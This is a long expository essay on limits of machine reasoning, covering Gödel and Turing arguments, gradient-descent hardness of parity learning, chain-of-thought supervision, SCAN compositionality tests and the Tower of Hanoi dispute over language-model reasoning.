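There are problems that no program can solve. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose there were such a program, H. We could then write a program D that reads another program's text and uses H to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H predicts that it would stop, D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist.

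No neural network can always tell whether a program will stop, because a computer runs the network and no computer program can do this. People don't seem able to either. A program that searches for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture stops exactly when the conjecture is false, so anyone who could always tell whether programs stop could settle every such conjecture.

Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931 about any formal system F (a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems) that is consistent and includes basic arithmetic. He showed how to write a statement of arithmetic, G, that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G, G would be false and F would contradict itself. Since F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

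The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that this shows no machine can be equivalent to a human mind. His argument was that any machine that proves theorems corresponds to some system F and so can't prove its own G, but a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and proposed that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

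The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam made in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument, is that the mathematician has proved only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove that too. To prove G itself, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. People can reasonably claim to know this about a short list of familiar axioms, but not about a system complicated enough to match everything a mathematician can do, which might run to billions of weights. People also have their own versions of G. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley suggested the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself.

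Penrose tried to close this gap by arguing that mathematicians know their own reasoning to be sound, at least when they are careful. If they also knew that they were equivalent to F, they could conclude that F is consistent and prove G. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that a reasoner who is certain of its own soundness runs into a contradiction even if it doesn't assume it is a machine. Penrose's argument therefore counts against that certainty rather than against the idea that mathematicians are machines.

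Gödel's theorem also applies only to systems that never contradict themselves, whereas mathematicians make mistakes and correct them. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". A language model that guesses, checks and sometimes gets things wrong is not the kind of machine Lucas had in mind. If Penrose is right about the brain, his limit applies equally to Marcus's symbolic programs and Chollet's program search.

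## What gradient descent can find

Turing's and Gödel's limits apply to every computer, but gradient descent has additional limits. Training may never find the weights that would let a network solve a problem perfectly, even when such weights exist. The clearest case is a puzzle that an ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations handles easily.

### A puzzle with no partial credit

In the parity problem over an unknown subset, a learner must predict whether a fixed set of positions in a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. It sees example strings with the correct answers, but not which positions count, and must then predict the answer for new strings.

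Suppose there are four bits and the secret positions are 1 and 3. The string 1011 gives "even" because it has two 1s in those positions, and 1100 gives "odd" because it has one. A learner that guesses positions 1 and 2 has one position right, but its answers are correct only when bits 2 and 3 are equal. This happens for exactly half of all strings, so the learner does no better than chance. The same is true of every other wrong guess, so a learner that has found 24 of 25 secret positions scores the same as one that has found none.

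This is a problem for gradient descent, which relies on small improvements to the weights producing small improvements in the loss. Algebra can find the secret without such gradual progress. If 1100 gives "odd" and 0100 gives "even", the first position must be part of the secret, because the strings differ only there. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, combines examples systematically in this way and needs only slightly more examples than there are bits. The examples therefore contain enough information to find the secret, and the difficulty lies in how gradient descent uses them.

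### A network that contains its own teacher

Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that one kind of gradient descent can learn anything a fast algorithm can learn, including parities, and that another kind can't learn parities.

The positive theorem is about updating the weights after every single example. Suppose some algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Then there is a network of polynomial size that learns the same class to almost the same accuracy when gradient descent trains it one example at a time. To prove this, Abbe and Sandon design a network that runs the other algorithm:

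1. Part of the network is a circuit that carries out the algorithm's calculations. Its units always receive totals so large that their outputs sit at a flat maximum or minimum. Small changes in the weights then have no effect, so the gradient is zero and training leaves the circuit alone.
2. Each bit of the algorithm's memory is the sign of one particular weight. The circuit can open or close the path by which a gradient reaches that weight. If the path is open and the network's answer is wrong, the update flips the sign.
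3. A correct answer produces no error and therefore no update. To get round this, the circuit guesses the label at random, prepares to store the example with that label, and outputs the opposite. If the guess was right, the output is wrong and the update stores the example. If the guess was wrong, nothing changes.
4. When the memory holds enough examples, the circuit stops guessing and starts answering.

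For parities, the circuit can run Gaussian elimination. With 50 bits, it needs 2,550 bits of memory for the stored examples, plus a small counter. It needs about 100 examples because it wastes roughly half of them.

The result depends on a specially designed starting network. Its weights don't depend on which positions are secret, and in a more general version they don't depend on the type of problem either. But the designer has built a complete learning algorithm into the network, and gradient descent only flips stored bits. Networks normally start from random weights, which contain no such algorithm. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to train a network this way. They conclude from the theorem that nobody can prove a general limit on gradient descent without saying more about how the network starts or how the training runs.

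### How averaging hides the answer

Developers usually average the gradient over a batch of examples before each update. Abbe and Sandon's negative theorem covers training with large batches and a little random noise in every update. It depends on how much the functions that the learner has to choose between resemble one another, which they call cross-predictability (CP). If the two possible answers are written as +1 and −1,

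CP = average over F and F′ of (average over X of F(X) × F′(X))²

Here F and F′ are two functions drawn at random from the candidates, and X is a random input. The inner average is 1 if F and F′ always agree and 0 if they agree half the time. Any two different parities agree half the time, so for parities CP is the chance of drawing the same subset twice, which is one divided by the number of possible subsets.

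The theorem gives a minimum for the error, meaning the share of new cases that the trained network gets wrong:

error ≥ 1/2 − (1/σ) × JF × (1/m + CP)^(1/4)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, m is the batch size, and JF is the "junk flow". To calculate the junk flow, we imagine training the same network on random labels, multiply the size of the average gradient at each step by the step size, and add up the results. It measures how far gradients would push the weights if there were nothing to learn.

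For strings of 50 bits and a very large batch, the last factor works out as follows.

| Secret positions | Possible subsets | CP | Last factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about 1/1,225 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 126 trillion | about 1 in 1.26 × 10¹⁴ | 0.0003 |

If the junk flow is 100 times the noise, the network's error with 25 secret positions must be at least 0.47, which is barely better than guessing. With two secret positions, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which doesn't limit the error. Gradient descent can learn parities over any small fixed number of positions.

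The bound depends heavily on batch size. With a batch of one, the last factor is about 1 and the bound is useless, as it must be if the positive theorem is true. With a batch of a million and 25 secret positions, the factor is about 0.03, because 1/m is much larger than CP. For long enough strings of n bits, noise with a variance of only 2^(−n/10) is enough to make any training run of fewer than 2^(n/10) steps fail, within similarly generous limits on step size and gradients.

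Such faint noise can do so much damage because the signal is even fainter. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, explain this with an earlier theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. When we average the gradient over all strings, almost all of it is the same whichever positions are secret. The part that depends on the secret shrinks with the square root of the number of candidate subsets. For 126 trillion subsets, its typical size is at most about one eleven-millionth of the limit on the network's own gradients.

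Neither theorem covers the most common case, a network that starts from random weights and trains on small batches without added noise. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that such a network fails too, and they report some evidence in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018). They generated pictures of 13-by-13 grids, colouring each square black with probability one half, and trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 of them to tell whether the number of black squares was even. The network learned to classify the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. Elimination would have needed little more than 169 examples.

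Parities therefore show a real limit of the learning rule, since another method solves the same problem from the same data. How much this matters for general reasoning depends on how many important problems resemble parities. Abbe and Sandon think that pictures and sounds do not. The objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, and that is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to have a slight response to that pixel already, which gradient descent can strengthen. Text contains many partial clues of this kind, from spelling up to the subject of a paragraph. Codes and ciphers are much closer to parities, because their designers try to remove every such clue.

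A system can also get around the limit without gradient descent finding the secret positions. A language model that has learned to write programs can write one that does Gaussian elimination and run it on the examples in its prompt. This is a more natural version of Abbe and Sandon's construction, because the learning algorithm comes from ordinary training on text and code rather than from a designer.

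### Showing the steps

Parity becomes easy to learn if the training data includes the intermediate results. Suppose the secret positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the string is 01100001. A running parity includes the bit at one more of these positions at each step.

| Secret position | Bit | Running parity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | odd |
| 3 | 1 | even |
| 5 | 0 | even |
| 8 | 1 | odd |

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that each result depends on at most two earlier values, the previous result and one new bit. In the 50-bit problem with 25 secret positions, the first step that combines two bits has 1,225 possible pairs to choose from. The last step can also draw on the 23 results before it, which makes 2,628 pairs. The network makes 24 of these choices, and the training data shows separately whether each one is right, whereas without the steps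 it would have to pick one of 126 trillion subsets at once.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave a proof of this idea in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. They showed that a simple recurrent network can learn the parity of an unknown half of the bits in a polynomial number of updates if it trains on the intermediate results, whereas gradient training on the final answers alone takes exponentially long. Errors can build up once the network has to rely on its own earlier steps, but they showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates at each step, measured with correct earlier results. If each of 24 steps goes wrong one time in a thousand, the final answer is wrong at most 2.4% of the time.

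Their theorem extends to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. The difficulty with parities is particular to gradient descent, but if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, this larger class includes functions that no fast algorithm can learn from inputs and final answers alone, without the intermediate steps.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) showed that even a predictor with no hidden layers, which chooses each token by a weighted sum of the earlier ones, can learn any efficiently computable function from examples that show the right steps. For example, a single layer can't compute XOR directly, but it can first write down whether both inputs are 1, and then work out the answer from the inputs and that extra token. Choosing a definite token at each step provides the nonlinearity that a purely linear network lacks.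 *Position* (2025) derives the same theorem from compositional sparsity, the more general idea that complicated functions are built from simple ones with few inputs each.

Malach also tested a fairly simple network, with 775 million weights and no attention, on four-digit multiplication. After training on examples that spelled out the whole multiplication method, it got 96.9% of new problems exactly right. GPT-4, the leading general model of the time, got 5.3% in another team's test.

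Malach suggests that if any computer program could be generally intelligent, then in theory a simple next-token predictor could learn to be too. But the training examples would have to show the program's internal steps, and nobody has such a program to copy. Malach acknowledges the need for these steps and proposes measuring it as "length complexity", the number of intermediate tokens a learner needs to see.

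Using fewer steps makes each one harder to learn. Combining five bits at a time instead of two would cut the 24 steps to six, but the first step would have about 2.1 million candidates instead of 1,225. This may explain why He and colleagues' networks could not follow five cups when writing down only some of the results.

Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer given correct intermediate results as input learns any parity in a single, very large update. They also ran a more realistic experiment with small updates, 64-bit strings, 32 secret positions and 100,000 examples. A network trained only on final answers stopped improving almost immediately, at the loss it would have had by always answering zero, and adding layers didn't help. A network given correct earlier steps during training solved the problem.

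A third network had to build each step on its own earlier answers. It got better at the early steps but never at the final answer, because its mistakes corrupted the later steps. It succeeded only when Kim and Suzuki added a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones had become informative. Even then, the loss compared every step with the correct result, so the network did not discover the steps on its own. Their transformer also had a fixed component that turned the average of two bits into their parity, so training only had to learn which two positions to combine.

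Some of this knowledge can transfer between problems. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) covers the simpler task of finding the parity of a whole string. Gradient descent provably trains a one-layer transformer to do this when its intermediate steps are supervised. A transformer trained only on an easier string problem could also find parity without further training, by repeatedly applying what it had learned to its own output.

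### The globality barrier

Parities are an artificial problem, so Abbe, Bengio and colleagues looked for a measure of difficulty that would also apply to more familiar reasoning. Their example is chaining implications. If a implies b and b implies c, then a implies c. A transformer trained on random sets of implications soon reached over 80% accuracy, but apparently by a shortcut. A statement that appears in many implications is more likely to be connected to any other, and the network could use that without following any chain.

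The cycle task is designed to remove the shortcut. The input is a list of links between points. The links form either one large ring or two rings half the size, and the network has to say whether two marked points are connected. With 14 points, the choice is between one ring of 14 and two rings of seven. Every point has exactly two links in both cases, and any six links look the same in both, so a network has to consider at least seven links together to get any information about the answer.

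They call this number the globality degree. More exactly, it is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, give non-negligible information about the answer. They conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance only if this number stays constant as the problem grows. In the cycle task it grows with the size of the rings, and in practice the training needed rose roughly exponentially. With 14 or more points, a model with 10 million weights failed to learn the task in 100,000 updates.

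Abbe and colleagues have proved the barrier only for a variant with one or three rings. Their proof relies on technical assumptions, including that gradients are averaged over all possible inputs or over very large batches. The general statement is still a conjecture.

They also asked whether a scratchpad, where the network can write before answering, would help. Supervising the steps helped as much as it does with parity. A network trained on examples of tracing the ring link by link learned the task easily, because each step required very little information. A scratchpad without supervised steps didn't help, because when the loss depends only on the final answer, training gives the network no information about what to write. They proved that the barrier remains in this case for the same variant of the task. The limit is on learning rather than expressivity, since a transformer with room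 to write could in principle solve any problem in P.

Even the supervised network failed on rings that needed 12 steps when all its training examples took six, although the number of points and links was the same. Abbe and colleagues fixed this by hiding from the network everything it had written except its latest step. The network then had to learn a rule for getting from one step to the next, which it could apply more times than it had in training.

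These results are about networks that learn one task from scratch. A language model has already been trained on a great many worked solutions, many of which involve following chains of links, so it may already have learned most of the steps a new puzzle requires. Whether reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can produce steps nobody has written down is a separate question.

### Arguments that learning cannot work at all

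Several broader arguments, not tied to any particular task, would rule out a learned general reasoner. The oldest comes from Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest, who proved in 1988 that training even a network with two hidden units and one output unit is NP-complete. Deciding whether any weights make such a network fit a given set of examples is as hard as satisfiability. Abbe and Sandon note that finding the weights with the lowest training error is NP-hard for neural networks in general.

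Blum and Rivest's theorem is about the worst possible set of examples, and it assumes that the learner needs the best weights for a network of fixed size. Developers don't need a perfect fit or the smallest network, and fitting the training data is often easy if the network has more weights than it needs. The network that failed on the dot pictures fitted its 1,000 training examples without trouble but failed to generalise, which the theorem doesn't address.

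The no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner with no prior preferences can't beat chance on new cases. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the usual reply that some good model exists for any particular computable function. Generalisation depends on whether a learner's built-in preferences suit the problems it will meet. Convolutional networks, for example, suit photographs but would be a poor choice if pixels had nothing to do with their neighbours. The theorems also apply to brains, which nevertheless have preferences that work well enough in this universe.

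*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the definition of general intelligence. A system that scores 95% on 99 kinds of task and 10% on the hundredth averages about 94% if the tasks are equally common, but 10% if it is given only the last kind. For any system, the lowest average over all possible mixtures of tasks is its score on its worst task. Anyone who says that a system is generally capable therefore has to say which mixture they mean, or at least limit the possible mixtures. This requirement is fair and isn't an obstacle to building such a system, and comparing a system with capable people in most subjects goes some way towards meeting it.

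The most ambitious argument is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues. They say they have formally proved that creating human-like cognition is computationally intractable, and that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

Guerzhoy sets out how the proof works. An engineer can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution of situations and the ways people behave in them. The task is to find a program, no longer than some limit, that produces suitable behaviour noticeably more often than random choice would. Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. There, a learner draws examples from some distribution and has to decide between two possibilities: either a short program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does meaningfully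 better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that this is intractable. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose that some fast method could learn human-like behaviour from examples.
2. Give it the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem instead.
3. If a short program predicts the labels, the method will find one that beats chance. If none does, it can't.
4. So checking the method's output would quickly solve an intractable problem, and no such method can exist.

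Guerzhoy objects to the second step. A method may be able to learn how people behave without being able to learn every set of data that a computer could generate. Human behaviour is highly structured. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. The proof requires a method to succeed on any distribution, so it shows only that some distributions are impossible to learn, which computer scientists already knew. To reach their conclusion, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of those distributions.

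Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof depends on the data being about people. If we replaced "human-like AI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a collection of photographs, the proof would show that learning to do this is intractable, although a convolutional network did it in 2012. The proof would even apply to telling whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

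Van Rooij and colleagues could try to rescue the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes the hard cases, since people can carry out algorithms, including those used in ciphers. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and use pen and paper for anything complicated. If the data includes what they wrote, the problem may become much easier, for the same reason that a running parity is easier to learn than a final answer. If the data leaves it out, the learning problem may be impossible but not very interesting. Nobody can learn to predict messages encoded with a secret random key, so a machine's failure to do so wouldn't show that it lacked intelligence.

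Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. The proof's formal standard was also low, since the program only has to beat random choice by a noticeable margin, and language models do far better than that at continuing human text. Their success doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, but it makes it hard to believe that human behaviour is one of the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning will succeed, and he says that good built-in preferences for general intelligence might never be found.

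### Solutions that training missed

Two experiments from September 2026 show how training can miss a solution that exists. In *The Geometry of Logic*, Lopes, Li and colleagues (2026) first set the weights of a very small transformer by hand so that it always gave the exact answer to sums such as 12 + 3 − 5. The network marked each number that followed a minus sign and used a gate to treat those numbers differently.

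They then tried to find such a solution by training, using 12 variations of the network and its training, including one that began with easier problems. They ran each variation 50 times, and none of the 600 runs found such a solution. Networks with the standard set-up had a median error of 15.5 on numbers up to 100, which they had trained on, and nearly 6,000 on numbers between 2,000 and 5,000. The variation that did best on the familiar numbers, with an error of 1.8, had one of the largest errors on the new ones, almost 12,000.

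Lopes and colleagues think that the sizes of the numbers kept training from developing the gate. A bigger number tends to mean a bigger answer, so training quickly finds a rough formula based on size, and there is then little pressure to develop the gate. When they changed the design so that the gate could respond only to the signs, the median error on large numbers fell to about 40, with gradient descent still setting the weights. The networks were tiny and trained for only 2,000 steps, so larger ones might develop the gate without this change, and an error of 40 is still not exact subtraction. But the experiment shows that a change of architecture can bring training close to a solution that it would otherwise miss.

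In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) kept the network the same and changed only how gradients flowed through it. Their model applies one small transformer block many times before it answers. It is given an arithmetic expression without its operators, along with the result, and has to fill in the operators. With eight numbers, there are up to 16,384 combinations of operators. The results were at most 101 in training and from 102 to 201 in the harder test.

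Sending gradients back through all the repetitions takes a lot of computation and can be unstable, so developers often use only the last few. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which repetitions to use, keeping the data, starting seed and forward pass the same. One choice gave 99.6% accuracy on the familiar range but only 17.88% on the new one. Another, which sent gradients through the same number of repetitions in a different arrangement, gave 96.34% and 71.16%. The two networks differed only in their training, so both could have had the better weights, but only one run reached them. The comparison used only one seed, so luck may account for part of the difference.

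## Do trained networks apply rules or match patterns?

The network that did best on Lopes and colleagues' familiar sums had apparently learned a shortcut instead of the rule, but this showed only when it was tested on larger numbers. To tell a rule from a shortcut, researchers look for problems on which the two give different answers. Neural networks have a long record of failing such tests. Some of these failures have since disappeared, and some were partly due to flaws in the tests.

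### Learning to "jump twice"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity into an experiment. They invented a language called SCAN, whose 20,910 commands translate into sequences of actions. "Walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. The language has only 13 words, so anyone who works out what each word does can translate every command.

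They trained recurrent networks of 180 different designs and tested them in three ways. In the first test, they trained on a random 80% of the commands, and the best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. When they trained on only 4% of the commands, accuracy was still about 93%. In the second, they trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested on commands that needed 24 to 48. The best network got only 20.8% right. In the third, the training set included "jump" only by itself but the other verbs in every combination, and the networks were tested on commands like "jump twice". The networks failed badly. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) gives a score of 12.5% for recurrent networks on this test.

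The networks failed on long commands partly because they ended their answers at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni gave the best network the correct number of actions, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. The "jump" failure resembles that of Marcus's even-number network, since nothing in the training data showed that "jump" could combine with other words.

In *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), Bastings, Baroni and colleagues showed that SCAN did not always test the kind of generalisation it was meant to. They reversed the task, so that networks had to infer the command from the actions, and found that success in one direction did not guarantee success in the other. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones on SCAN, but their errors were not systematic, so they had probably not mastered the rules either.

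The comparison with people was also a little unfair. Someone who hears a new verb and immediately understands "dax twice" has already learned thousands of verbs. These small networks had been trained on only a handful, and their training had never required learning a new word from a single example.

### Practice at learning new words

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave that kind of practice to an ordinary transformer with no built-in symbols. Each exercise used a different, randomly generated grammar. The network received a few instructions with their answers, then had to follow a new instruction that combined the same words. Because the meanings kept changing, memorising them was useless. To lower its loss, the network had to get good at working out meanings from examples and combining them.

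Lake and Baroni then froze the weights and compared the network with 25 people. Each person studied 14 examples in an invented language and followed ten new instructions. People gave exactly the answer the rules required 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The network's error rate also fell below 1% on SCAN's tests of new words, including "jump".

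Lake and Baroni included human-like mistakes in the training answers, at about the rate people made them, which makes the network's close match with people less impressive. A better sign that the network had learned the rules is that the best of ten training runs got every answer right when Lake and Baroni took its most likely response each time. However, the SCAN tests covered new words in familiar kinds of sentence, not new sentence structures. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar result with colours and animals. After training on many tasks, a network could handle combinations missing from its examples.

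Backpropagation trained both the networks that failed on "jump twice" and the one that succeeded, so it did not cause the failures. Large language models probably get some of the same practice without anyone planning it, because ordinary text often introduces new names and technical terms and then uses them in new sentences.

### When a network learns the rule before it memorises

A network may also memorise its training data before it has had time to find the rule. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained small networks to generate pictures made of 36 black or white squares. They divided the squares into groups and, without giving the networks this rule, made every group in the training pictures have an even number of black squares. A group of three, for example, had either none or two.

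Wang and colleagues recorded when 90% of the generated pictures obeyed the rule, and when 10% were copies of training pictures. Between those two points, the network mostly produced new pictures that followed the rule. Learning the rule took about 1,000 training steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. No network learned it for groups of nine or more within a million steps, which fits what we know about parity. The size of the groups hardly affected when copying began. That depended on the number of training pictures, N:

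steps before copying ≈ 35 × N^1.14

This gives about 95,000 steps for 1,024 pictures and 460,000 for 4,096. For groups of six, networks trained on 1,024 or 2,048 pictures memorised them before learning the rule, while those trained on 4,096 or more learned the rule first. More data therefore helped by delaying memorisation. Larger networks both learned the rule and memorised the pictures sooner.

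Even the successful networks mostly made new pictures by rearranging groups they had seen in training. They followed the rule for whole pictures while reusing memorised pieces, so a network can apply rules and match patterns at the same time. Wang and colleagues found the same two stages in a small language-model design and with other puzzles, including Sudoku. We can't apply the step counts to large language models, but the experiment suggests why more varied data can lead networks to learn rules as well as memorise more examples.

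### Longer sums and irrelevant kiwis

Multiplication is a harder test because the method taught at school works for numbers of any length. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. After they trained the older GPT-3 on a very large number of examples, it was almost perfect on numbers of the lengths in those examples but failed almost completely on longer ones, even when the examples showed the working.

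Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen before. Some parts of an answer are easy to get this way, such as the last digit of a product, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. They also argued that small errors multiply in long calculations, but this argument, like LeCun's formula, ignores the possibility that a model could find and fix its mistakes.

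Malach later trained a network much smaller than GPT-4 to multiply four-digit numbers, so GPT-4's poor scores did not reflect a general limit on networks of its size. This result doesn't show that a network can multiply numbers longer than those it trained on. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) provides better evidence that networks can solve longer problems than they trained on. Small models that could read and write an external memory trained on logical problems with 10 linked steps, then solved problems with 1,000.

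Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested simpler arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They changed the names and numbers in word problems for schoolchildren, which lowered most models' scores, though only slightly for the strongest. They also added irrelevant facts. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such additions lowered scores by 17.5% to 65.7%, depending on the model.

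The drop after changing the numbers suggests that models partly remembered the original questions. But Kurtulush's later results with changed names and numbers show that memory can't account for most of their success. The kiwi mistake is harder to interpret. A model may have learned the shortcut of using every number in a word problem, but it's also reasonable to expect that people mention a fact because it matters. Models have since become much better at difficult mathematics, but this isn't direct evidence of whether they still make such mistakes, because contest problems seldom contain irrelevant facts.

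### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known dispute about rules and patterns began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple. Much of it is about the Tower of Hanoi, a children's puzzle in which a player moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

The solution repeats itself. To move n disks, move the top n − 1 to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third, and then move the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, this gives

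M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three disks take 7, but each move is easy to choose. The player moves the smallest disk to the next peg on every odd-numbered move, always cycling through the pegs in the same direction, and makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk on every even-numbered move.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this and three other puzzles, which they could make harder without changing the rules. They compared standard language models with "reasoning" models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Most models had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move.

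On easy puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on hard ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. Near that point their chains of thought became shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods might face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

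A sudden collapse doesn't prove that a model isn't following the rule. The model might apply the rule correctly but make a random slip once in every thousand moves.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ |

Random slips at a constant rate would also take a model from solving nearly every puzzle to solving almost none within a few disks. But they don't fit the details of Apple's results, where something about the larger puzzles made errors more likely from the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved five disks, yet with 12 disks its first error came before move 50. At the error rate in the table, half of all attempts would get past move 690. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, it did slightly worse.

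### What the critics found

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objected that the length of the models' answers was limited. But at about ten tokens per move, even a 12-disk solution takes only about 41,000 tokens. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit and argued instead that models cut long answers short. In another user's test, for example, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

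This explains some unfinished answers but not illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found a limit of roughly seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1, even though no answers were cut off.

Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, River Crossing, was much more damaging. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Apple's boat held three people in the larger puzzles, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their analysis to five pairs or fewer, but said that their conclusion stood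 because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the puzzle. The model had little difficulty with three pairs, or even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. A boat for four makes the puzzle easy because one pair can stay on board and ferry the others across one pair at a time. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, but they repeat the same step. The model struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solutions are much shorter but harder to find. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how much reasoning is needed to find it.

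Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, rather than list all 32,767 moves themselves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models had probably seen such programs in training, and that a teacher who sets an integration problem wants to know whether the student can integrate, not whether software can. Their point about training is reasonable for this puzzle, which is a standard programming exercise. But writing a correct general program still shows that a model can produce the rule, even if it fails to carry it out move by move.

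Gary Marcus welcomed Apple's results in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), but acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He replied that general AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a sensible engineering goal, but it's a higher standard than matching capable people, who would probably use paper.

### A million moves without a mistake

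In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) got GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special reasoning training, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. They asked for one move at a time, giving the model the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replied with its move and the new position. They repeated each request until one answer had come up three more times than any other. They also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to be wrong.

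If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, the chance that the right one gets k votes ahead first is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a billion per move, or 0.1% over the whole puzzle. This assumes that errors are independent, which wasn't entirely true, since one move took 18 rounds of voting. Even so, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

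In Meyerson's experiment, the error rate for single moves, before any voting, stayed about the same however many disks there were, so the model could evidently apply the rule to a large puzzle as well as to a small one when it was given the current position. In Apple's test, errors became more likely as the puzzles grew. According to Lawsen, the models in that test usually went straight to a list of moves on large puzzles, so they had to keep track of the disks without writing down their positions. The transformers that tracked five cups had a similar problem when they could not write down the order after each move.

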